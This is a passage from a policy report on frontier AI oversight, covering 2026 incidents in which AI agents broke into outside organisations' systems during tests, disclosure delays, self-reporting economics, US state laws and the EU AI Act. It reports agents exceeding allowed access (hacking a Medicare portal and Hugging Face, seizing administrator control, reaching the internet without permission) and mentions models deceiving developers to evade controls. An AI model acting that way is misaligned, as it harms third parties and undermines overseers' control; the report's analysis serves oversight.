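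The nearest equivalent of a road test would be records of what a model does in real use. Zou's satellite data provided such a record for air pollution on days when the monitors were off. A regulator could choose a random sample of a developer's logs, have personal details removed, and compare the model's conduct with its test results. For an unreleased model, the logs would come from the developer's own staff, and evaluators inside the company could read them before release. OpenAI researchers have proposed building tests from real conversations by having the new model rewrite the last reply. However, Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model biased the ratings even after they replaced several messages. Logs and rebuilt conversations cover only situations that have already come up, so regulators will still need staged tests for rare and dangerous ones.

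## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what authorities knew and when

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. Between April and July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside organisations' computer systems while the companies were training them or running staged tests. The dates on which developers, authorities and the public found out give a rough measure of what a regulator could observe.

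### Four incidents

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In tests involving Irregular, a security firm based in Tel Aviv, Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations and Google's Gemini breached three companies.

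| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Authority learned | Public learned | First to disclose publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
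| Three companies (Google) | May | By late July | Date unknown | 18 September | Wall Street Journal |

The Medicare dates come mostly from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates for the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates for its own breaches. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google said it had notified authorities, but doesn't say which ones or when.

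| Incident | Event to developer learning | Developer to authority | Developer to public | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | 97 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Authority learned first | 1 day for OpenAI's role | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | 85–114 days | Unknown | 6 days | 91–120 days |
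| Google | Up to 91 days | Unknown | At least 49 days | 110–140 days |

The ranges are for breaches where only the month is public. Hugging Face itself noticed the attack, and the public heard about it within a week. In the other three cases, the public heard after about three months or more.

The date of 20 July favours OpenAI, because its staff had seen problems earlier. According to the company's report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents misusing an internal software store, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, four days before agents began to compromise Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI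 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

A legal duty to report what a company knows must therefore specify whose knowledge counts. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of what the agents were doing in early July. If only leaders' knowledge counts, a company can delay its duty to report by passing information up slowly. The duty must also cover near misses inside the company's own systems. A report of the June alert would have given an authority two weeks' notice of the danger, though the authority might not have understood the alert any better than OpenAI's staff did.

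Outside reviewers did not fill this gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes all the earlier warnings.

### What brought the breaches to light

Hugging Face found the intruder but couldn't identify it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI named its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

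The attack prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old records, and they found the Medicare breach and the three Claude breaches. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor its victims had noticed the Claude breaches. Without Hugging Face's discovery, these breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer.

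Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed the breaches only after the Wall Street Journal reported them in September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked, in that Gemini stopped before doing further damage. Google did make sure that the three companies knew, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* But companies that judge for themselves whether an incident was a failure can also control whether the public hears about it.

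No regulator uncovered any of the four.

### What happened to the warning in Australia

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. On the afternoon of 19 September, a representative of the responsible minister asked whether anyone had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute, and was told that no one had. The institute and the prime minister's office heard later that day, nine days after the email.

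The "authority" in the table was the victim, and the public body with expertise in AI was among the last to hear of the breach. A ministerial briefing on 18 September described it as low impact and without regulatory implications. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise it unless both sides agreed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would ask why government systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI was responsible for most of the 97 days, but the last 14 passed after it had told the government.

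OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had looked for technical counterparts. OpenAI now promises to notify victims even when its information is incomplete. Kwon said real-time monitoring had helped it alert the state of New South Wales to a newer breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, and the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time.

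The government's first account was also incomplete. In September, the deputy prime minister said the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared normal and involved only public information (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

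### Which reporting duties applied

The most relevant reporting duty was Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model that it never released. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so whether the duty applied could depend on what each model did. The Commission could not enforce the duty until August, after all four incidents.

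The model that breached the Medicare portal and one of the three Claude models were also unreleased. Anthropic explains that safety testing comes before release because developers don't yet know what a model can do. A duty that starts at release therefore does not cover the period when the developer understands the model least and often runs it without the usual safeguards.

At the time of the inquiry, the Australian government was still considering whether to require reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and officials were examining whether the breach had broken existing law. Kwon described OpenAI's approach as a standard for its voluntary actions. California's SB 53 was already in force, but whether it covered these breaches depended on its definition of a critical incident.

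### Why a firm would report itself

Economists have studied how a regulator can get firms to admit violations it can't see. In *Relational Enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) model a firm that knows whether it is complying and a regulator that can find out only through a costly inspection. From time to time, a shock tests the firm's compliance. A firm making full effort will probably be compliant after the shock, but bad luck can still cause a violation. Any violation lasts at least until the next shock.

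The regulator can't commit to future inspections. In the equilibrium that suits it best, the firm makes full effort and reports every lapse:

- While the firm reports that it is compliant, it pays nothing and the regulator inspects at fixed intervals.
- When it admits a lapse, it pays a one-off fine, and then a steady fine until it complies again. The regulator doesn't inspect during this time.
- If an inspection finds a lapse that the firm has hidden, the firm suffers the largest penalty available.

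Suppose full effort costs the firm 1 a year, shocks arrive twice a year on average, and a firm making full effort is compliant after nine in ten of them. The largest penalty is 20, and the firm and the regulator both discount the future at 10 percent a year. Under Wagner and Knoepfle's formulas, the regulator then inspects after every 1.1 years of unbroken reported compliance. Admitting a lapse costs the firm 1.2 if the last inspection was six months ago and 4.0 if it was a year ago, plus about 1.5 a year until it complies again.

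The firm discloses because admitting a lapse is cheaper than risking the penalty of 20. The one-off fine has to rise over time because otherwise a firm with a lapse might wait, hoping the next shock will restore compliance before the inspector arrives. Inspections stop during an admitted lapse because the regulator already knows what it would find, and the steady fine gives the firm a reason to fix the problem.

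Fixed dates also give the regulator a reason to carry out its inspections. If it misses one, the firm notices, concludes that the regulator has lost interest and stops making an effort. With random dates, the firm couldn't tell that an inspection had been missed, and Wagner and Knoepfle prove that a regulator without commitment gains nothing from random dates.

A regulator that can commit to random inspections needs far fewer of them. With the same numbers, it inspects a firm that reports compliance about once every seven years on average. The steady fine falls to about 1.2 a year and the one-off fine disappears. Random inspections are cheaper because a firm hiding a lapse risks discovery every day and can't wait for a known date. The firm also expects to pay less in fines when it is honest, so it has more to lose by lying.

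Wagner and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make random inspections believable. One body can plan them and another carry them out, as in German bank supervision, where the Bundesbank conducts audits that other authorities schedule. Or a regulator that oversees many firms can inspect a steady share of them and publish the results, so that everyone would see if it stopped inspecting. They expect the second method to work much less well in industries with a few large companies, such as aircraft manufacturing. Frontier AI is also such an industry, so separating the planner from the inspector is the more promising option for it.

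### Whether AI developers face these incentives

The model assumes a firm always knows when it has lapsed, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest breach. A law that punishes only concealment would give developers a reason not to look for lapses. The EPA's self-reporting programme deals with this by requiring firms to maintain an internal monitoring system, and an AI law could do the same.

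The incidents fit the model better in another respect. Periodic inspections work only if a lapse is still visible when the inspector arrives, and agents leave records that can reveal a lapse months later. Anthropic found its April breach in July, and OpenAI is searching as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If the developer had kept the records, an inspector with access to them could have found these breaches too. The records also show when a breach happened, which the regulator in the model can't tell. A law could therefore base the fine on the time between the breach and the report, regardless of what the company's leaders knew.

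The threat of discovery is much weaker than in the model. Suppose a developer loses 4 units by admitting a breach and 20 if it conceals the breach and somebody else reveals it. Disclosure is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email, so the chance of exposure was probably low. No regulator was inspecting these tests on a schedule, and it was unclear what the penalty for concealment would be. Wagner and Knoepfle cite Toffel and Short (2011), who found that voluntary disclosure schemes need monitoring to work.

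OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these breaches anyway. They may have wanted to help the victims fix their systems, or feared that an employee or journalist would reveal the breaches first. Silence had also become riskier after the Hugging Face attack, because outsiders were looking for similar cases. We can't tell from the four incidents which of these motives mattered. Google's case shows that a developer can inform its victims and still see no reason to inform the public.

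After its disclosure, OpenAI also faced a parliamentary inquiry in Australia, a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and a demand from 15 US states that it preserve its documents. All of this may be justified, but it gives developers a reason not to report their next breach. Under Wagner and Knoepfle's scheme, an honest firm would instead pay a predictable fine and face fewer inspections for a time.

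An AI regulator should probably not copy that break. In the model, the cause of an admitted lapse is understood, whereas a developer reporting a breach may not know what caused it, and the next breach could do irreversible harm. The regulator could instead promise a much smaller penalty for prompt reports and use its inspections to check the repair. This promise would also work only if developers believed it. A government under public pressure after a serious breach might be tempted to impose the full penalty, and other developers would then report less.

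### Breaches that nobody has disclosed

A breach enters the public record only if it is found and disclosed. Suppose two developers each have 20 breaches. The first finds 16 and discloses them all, while the second finds two and discloses one. Anyone judging by the public record would conclude that the first developer was 16 times as dangerous, even though it was more careful and honest.

Current incident counts can't be used to rank developers by safety, because the companies looked for different things in different amounts of material. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic first reported three breaches, then a fourth. Its July review covered 141,006 test runs, though the company later told the Australian inquiry that it had examined hundreds of millions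 of transcripts. A developer that has reported nothing may have had no breaches or may not have searched for them.

Incident databases can also mislead about timing. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is dated 30 July, the day of Anthropic's announcement, although the earliest breach was in April. A chart based on such dates would show a wave of incidents in late summer, but much of the increase came from companies searching their records after the Hugging Face attack.

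The table probably understates how long breaches take to surface, because it can include only those that already have. For example, a breach from June 2026 that takes a year to surface would not appear in it.

A regulator could get a better estimate by drawing its own random sample of each developer's test records and searching every sample the same way. Anthropic's July review found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If breaches were independent and equally common at other developers, a regulator would need about 70,000 runs from a developer to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one breach. Anthropic searched about twice that many and identified its three incidents within two days.

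## Company-written safety rules and the US laws that enforce them

An inspector who searches a developer's records needs a rule to check them against. In the United States, the developer mostly writes that rule itself. The leading companies published safety frameworks before any law required them. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them for not following it.

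This makes the developer the leader, because it sets the standard that the state then checks its conduct against. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models the company uses internally. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. The law sets no minimum, so a framework that promises very little could still comply.

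### What a developer is willing to promise

Suppose a developer considers publicly promising to finish a full set of tests before every release. The promise would earn it goodwill from customers and officials worth 3. One time in five, a rival is about to release first, and the developer then loses 20 by keeping the promise. The average loss from keeping it is therefore 4.

Let F be the penalty the developer expects if it breaks the promise. If F is 10, the developer makes the promise, breaks it whenever a rival gets close, and faces an average penalty of 2. If F is above 15, promising brings an average loss of more than 3, so the developer promises nothing. No value of F leads the developer to both make and keep the promise.

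If the goodwill is worth 5, a penalty above 20 achieves both. Like Schelling's house buyer, who welcomed his bet, the developer may even welcome such a penalty, because customers will give it less goodwill if they expect it to break its promise. A law that enforces company-written rules can therefore make a developer's promises more believable, but it can't get the developer to make promises that cost more to keep than they are worth to it.

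A New York State Senate bill, *S10456* (2026), would have a state office set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". It was still in committee in June 2026.

A developer can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. It could still adopt a weaker rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March and publish the rule on 31 March. The report that must accompany the release might reveal the change sooner, but requiring notice before a weaker rule takes effect would be a better safeguard.

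### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known safety framework, in 2023. The company originally pledged to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

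Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Critics reply that the pledge was supposed to withstand exactly this competitive pressure. Some conclude that no company can keep such a promise on its own, and want a public authority that can block a release.

This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, but with a company instead of a government. In 2023 the pledge required little of Anthropic and earned it trust. By 2026 a pause would have been expensive, and Anthropic could drop the pledge by rewriting a document. SB 53 would not prevent a company from doing this, as long as it published the new text and its reasons.

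One advantage of the change is that the new wording gives outsiders a more realistic idea of what Anthropic will do, whereas a regulator may rely on a pledge to pause that a company won't keep. But the new wording also gives rivals less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, which may make them less willing to hold back themselves.

### When rivals can hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only when the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Its chance per unit of time is then the hazard rate λ.

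A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Suppose both firms start level with safety research, and λ does not depend on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research.

- If both race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is below this amount, racing is worth the risk and permanent restraint is impossible.
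- A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When λ is above this amount, slowing down for a while pays even if the rival races regardless.
- When λ is between the two amounts, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm gets 0.40 if both hold back and 0.345 if both race. Both would prefer to hold back, but they can still get stuck in a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is slightly ahead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the race then resumes.

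Anthropic's argument is stronger if rivals would race whatever it does, while the critics' argument is stronger if rivals would respond to a pause by slowing down too. We can't determine from the model which is true, but it gives some support to a pledge that applies only when the company is ahead. The hazard depends on the most advanced AI model, so a pause by a firm that is level with or behind its rival doesn't reduce the hazard while the rival keeps racing.

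Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm then gains much less by racing. But a racing equilibrium can persist no matter how close g gets to 1, so more safety research alone may not be enough.

Restraint also depends on how quickly rivals notice a breach. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm's internal progress and the release that reveals it. During the delay, a firm can build a lead in secret, and its rival can race in response only after the lead exists. The next table applies their formula to the numbers above, with g reset to 0.5. The unit of time is arbitrary.

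| Hazard rate | Can restraint last? | Longest delay at which it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | – |
| 0.6 | Yes, if each firm expects it | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | Yes, if each firm expects it | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | Yes, if each firm expects it | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Yes | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, firms must detect a breach about seven times as fast as they do at 0.9. Verification therefore matters most when the danger is just large enough to make restraint possible.

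The model leaves out several difficulties. In it, both firms know and agree on the hazard, whereas real developers disagree strongly about the risk, and one that considers it small will race. There are also more than two frontier developers, some in China. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about harm to others.

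### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company and follows its unreleased models. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. No law enforces either promise, and in December 2026 it was still unclear whether any evaluator had started work under them. In May, METR had published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside companies, so work of this kind is feasible.

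Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could shorten or remove the delay in their model. To do so, evaluators would have to share some information with rivals or the public. Reporting only to the host company may improve its safety, but it doesn't inform its competitors. Companies will want to protect their trade secrets, so evaluators could publish only whether a company's best internal model has passed an agreed level of capability.

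The state laws don't fill this gap. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to publish its report on a model until it releases the model, which is when the delay ends anyway. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential.

### Three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois then adopted much of SB 53's text. The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (which amended the RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing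 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, but with a framework that goes into detail; register owners and contacts | As in California; register owners and contacts |
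| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened | 72 hours, on the same test as New York |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
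| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The incident-reporting duties cover models that a developer uses only internally, avoiding a major gap in the EU's reporting duty. In New York and Illinois, the deadline also runs from when the developer has enough facts, which makes it harder to delay a report by passing a warning slowly up to senior managers. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach, far longer than any of the three laws would have allowed if the breach had counted as a critical incident.

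It probably wouldn't have counted as a critical incident. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except during an evaluation designed to bring out such deception. Some of the 2026 breaches might fit this definition, but a developer could plausibly argue that its agents were careless rather than deceptive. The states may therefore learn little about near misses, even with short reporting deadlines.

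Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The audit also largely checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

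Lawmakers weakened some of these rules before enacting them. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) shows that an August 2025 draft of SB 53 included independent audits. The final law does not include them. New York originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that an amendment reduced both by 90 percent. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the new amounts "modest" and says the governor pressed for the reduction.

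The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which the state's House passed unanimously. The companies may have supported it because a law also binds their competitors, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues. A company that already publishes a framework and hires outside testers also gives up little by supporting a law that requires both.

New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of oversight, which partly protects the supervising offices from budget cuts. California's law doesn't provide this protection. Illinois also pays the penalties it collects into a fund run by its attorney general. This rewards enforcement, which, as in the inspection game, can reduce violations where a larger fine would not. But at $1 million a case, the reward may not cover the cost of suing a frontier developer.

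### Fines and revenue

Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion at the end of July. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for a first violation, about every eight minutes. The same amount would pay for less than two days of OpenAI's search of its records for past incidents.

Under the deterrence condition from the inspection game, such a fine can do little by itself. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $65 billion skips a test that its framework requires and releases a model a week early. If the model raises revenue by 1 percent, the extra week brings in about $12.5 million. Assume half of this is profit, so the gain g is about $6.2 million, while the loss L is a fine of $1 million. If the company forfeits the profit when caught, deterrence requires a detection probability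 of at least 6.2/7.2, or 86 percent.

But none of the three laws makes the company forfeit the profit. Even if the state is certain to catch it, the company pays $1 million for a first violation and keeps $5.2 million. To remove the gain, California would have to prove seven violations and win the maximum fine for each. Illinois or New York would need three, since their maximum fine rises to $3 million after the first violation. The $10 million fine that New York originally planned would have removed the expected gain with a single violation if the chance of a penalty was at least 62 percent.

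The penalty for failing to register is even smaller. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives it as $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees the developer owes. Registration resembles a licence because the law forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without it. However, a developer can register without the state accepting a safety case, and a fine this small would hardly force an unregistered developer to stop operating.

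A lawsuit may still hurt a developer far more than the fine does, through bad publicity, lost customers and the documents it has to hand over. American paper mills responded strongly even to small fines. The first case against a frontier developer might have a similar effect on other developers if it shows that the state is willing to act, but the attorneys general are free not to bring one.

### An allegation, but no known case

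Only California could have sued a developer under one of these laws by December 2026, because the other two were not yet in force. It appears not to have. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states demanded that the company preserve documents, but these are steps in investigations, not cases under a frontier AI law.

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its safety framework. The group argued that at that level the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

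OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

No court or regulator has publicly settled the dispute, and the allegation alone doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law. But the company's answer reveals a weakness in the system, because a developer that writes its own rule can leave the wording unclear and explain later what it meant. Schelling warned that vague commitments invite this kind of argument. A legislature could require courts to interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. Developers would then write more clearly, though they might also promise less.

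Outsiders would also have trouble proving that a developer skipped a safeguard. SB 53 gives no agency a specific right to inspect a developer's models or test records. But it protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and these employees may be the state's best source of evidence. A New York State Senate bill, *S. 10373*, would add an outside verifier who also checks whether a company's public statements match the findings. Such a verifier could have examined OpenAI's claim about autonomy.

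### Regulating companies instead of models

A developer can also avoid a rule by building models the rule doesn't cover. The three laws count a model as frontier only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a poor indicator of danger. Shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power when a user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the limit.

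Training compute is also increasingly hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count. Each answer gives developers a way to stay just below the threshold. To stop them, regulators would have to investigate training practices, and those investigations wouldn't make anyone safer.

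One proposal would apply the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power. The rules could then cover everything a company does that creates risk, including how it guards its research secrets and protects its safety systems from sabotage by employees. Supervisors would also learn about new dangers before anyone knew which property of a model to regulate.

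The state laws adopt only part of this approach. They use revenue to identify large developers, but they require a developer's framework to cover only models above the compute limit. A large company could therefore leave a capable small model out of its framework. Revenue is also a worse test than spending, since a well-funded laboratory with few customers can train a dangerous model without earning $500 million a year. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt those updates.

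The main weakness of regulating only large companies is that dangerous capabilities may spread to small ones. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed. A combined rule could cover every large developer, plus any other company whose model showed dangerous capabilities in tests. The second part would bring back the measurement problems, but for far fewer companies.

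### The federal government

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes its two methods, lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts in federal broadband funding. An executive order can't overturn a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and as of December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute on frontier models.

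The threat of federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, still weakens the states' commitment. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A developer deciding how much to invest in compliance must consider how long the state rules will last, and persuading Congress once could release it from all three.

Federal and state rules could also reinforce each other. All three state laws let the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own, and that standard can be a guidance document. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then falls short violates state law, so a state could make nonbinding federal guidance enforceable. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits.

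On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It could help companies that would hold back if they expected their rivals to do the same. To expect that, they would need to see one another's audit results, or at least a reliable summary.

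The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may have more power over these promises. An FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An inquiry is an early step and may end without a case, but the FTC doesn't need a new AI law to act against a company that misleads its customers. If a developer told customers it had hired an external auditor under the accord when it hadn't, the FTC could treat the claim as deception, even though the accord itself is unenforceable.

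## The EU AI Act: from legal powers to a first case

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator far stronger powers than any of the American state laws do. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from a frontier developer, test its models, order changes, remove a model from the European market and fine the company a share of its worldwide turnover. By early December 2026 the Commission had used only the power to demand information.

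### A year of duties without fines

The Act regulates companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ computing operations to train. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The Commission is reviewing this second threshold, which is a tenth of the 10²⁶ in the American state laws.

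Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also address the risk of large-scale harm. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists examples, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In between, officials held technical compliance dialogues, which were private talks about how companies assess and reduce risks (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission also planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists.

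A voluntary code of practice offers companies one way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Signatories promise to keep a standard set of documents on each model for at least ten years and to give them to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Inspectors can use these records to find old violations. A company that doesn't sign must comply in some other way.

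The year without fines gave a new regulator time to hire staff and learn how the companies work, but it also gave companies a reason to wait to comply. When the year ended, the AI Office found more than 30 companies that had neither published a full summary of their training data nor joined the dialogues, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. Some may have had a good excuse, because models already on the market in August 2025 get a transition period. But a missing public summary is about the easiest violation to detect, so compliance with duties that outsiders can't see may have been worse.

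### The ladder of powers

The Commission treats the dialogues as its first tool and can use its formal powers when talking isn't enough.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | More than 30 companies |
| Model evaluation | Demand access to a model and test it | None |
| Mitigation | Require the provider to reduce a risk | None |
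| Market restriction | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

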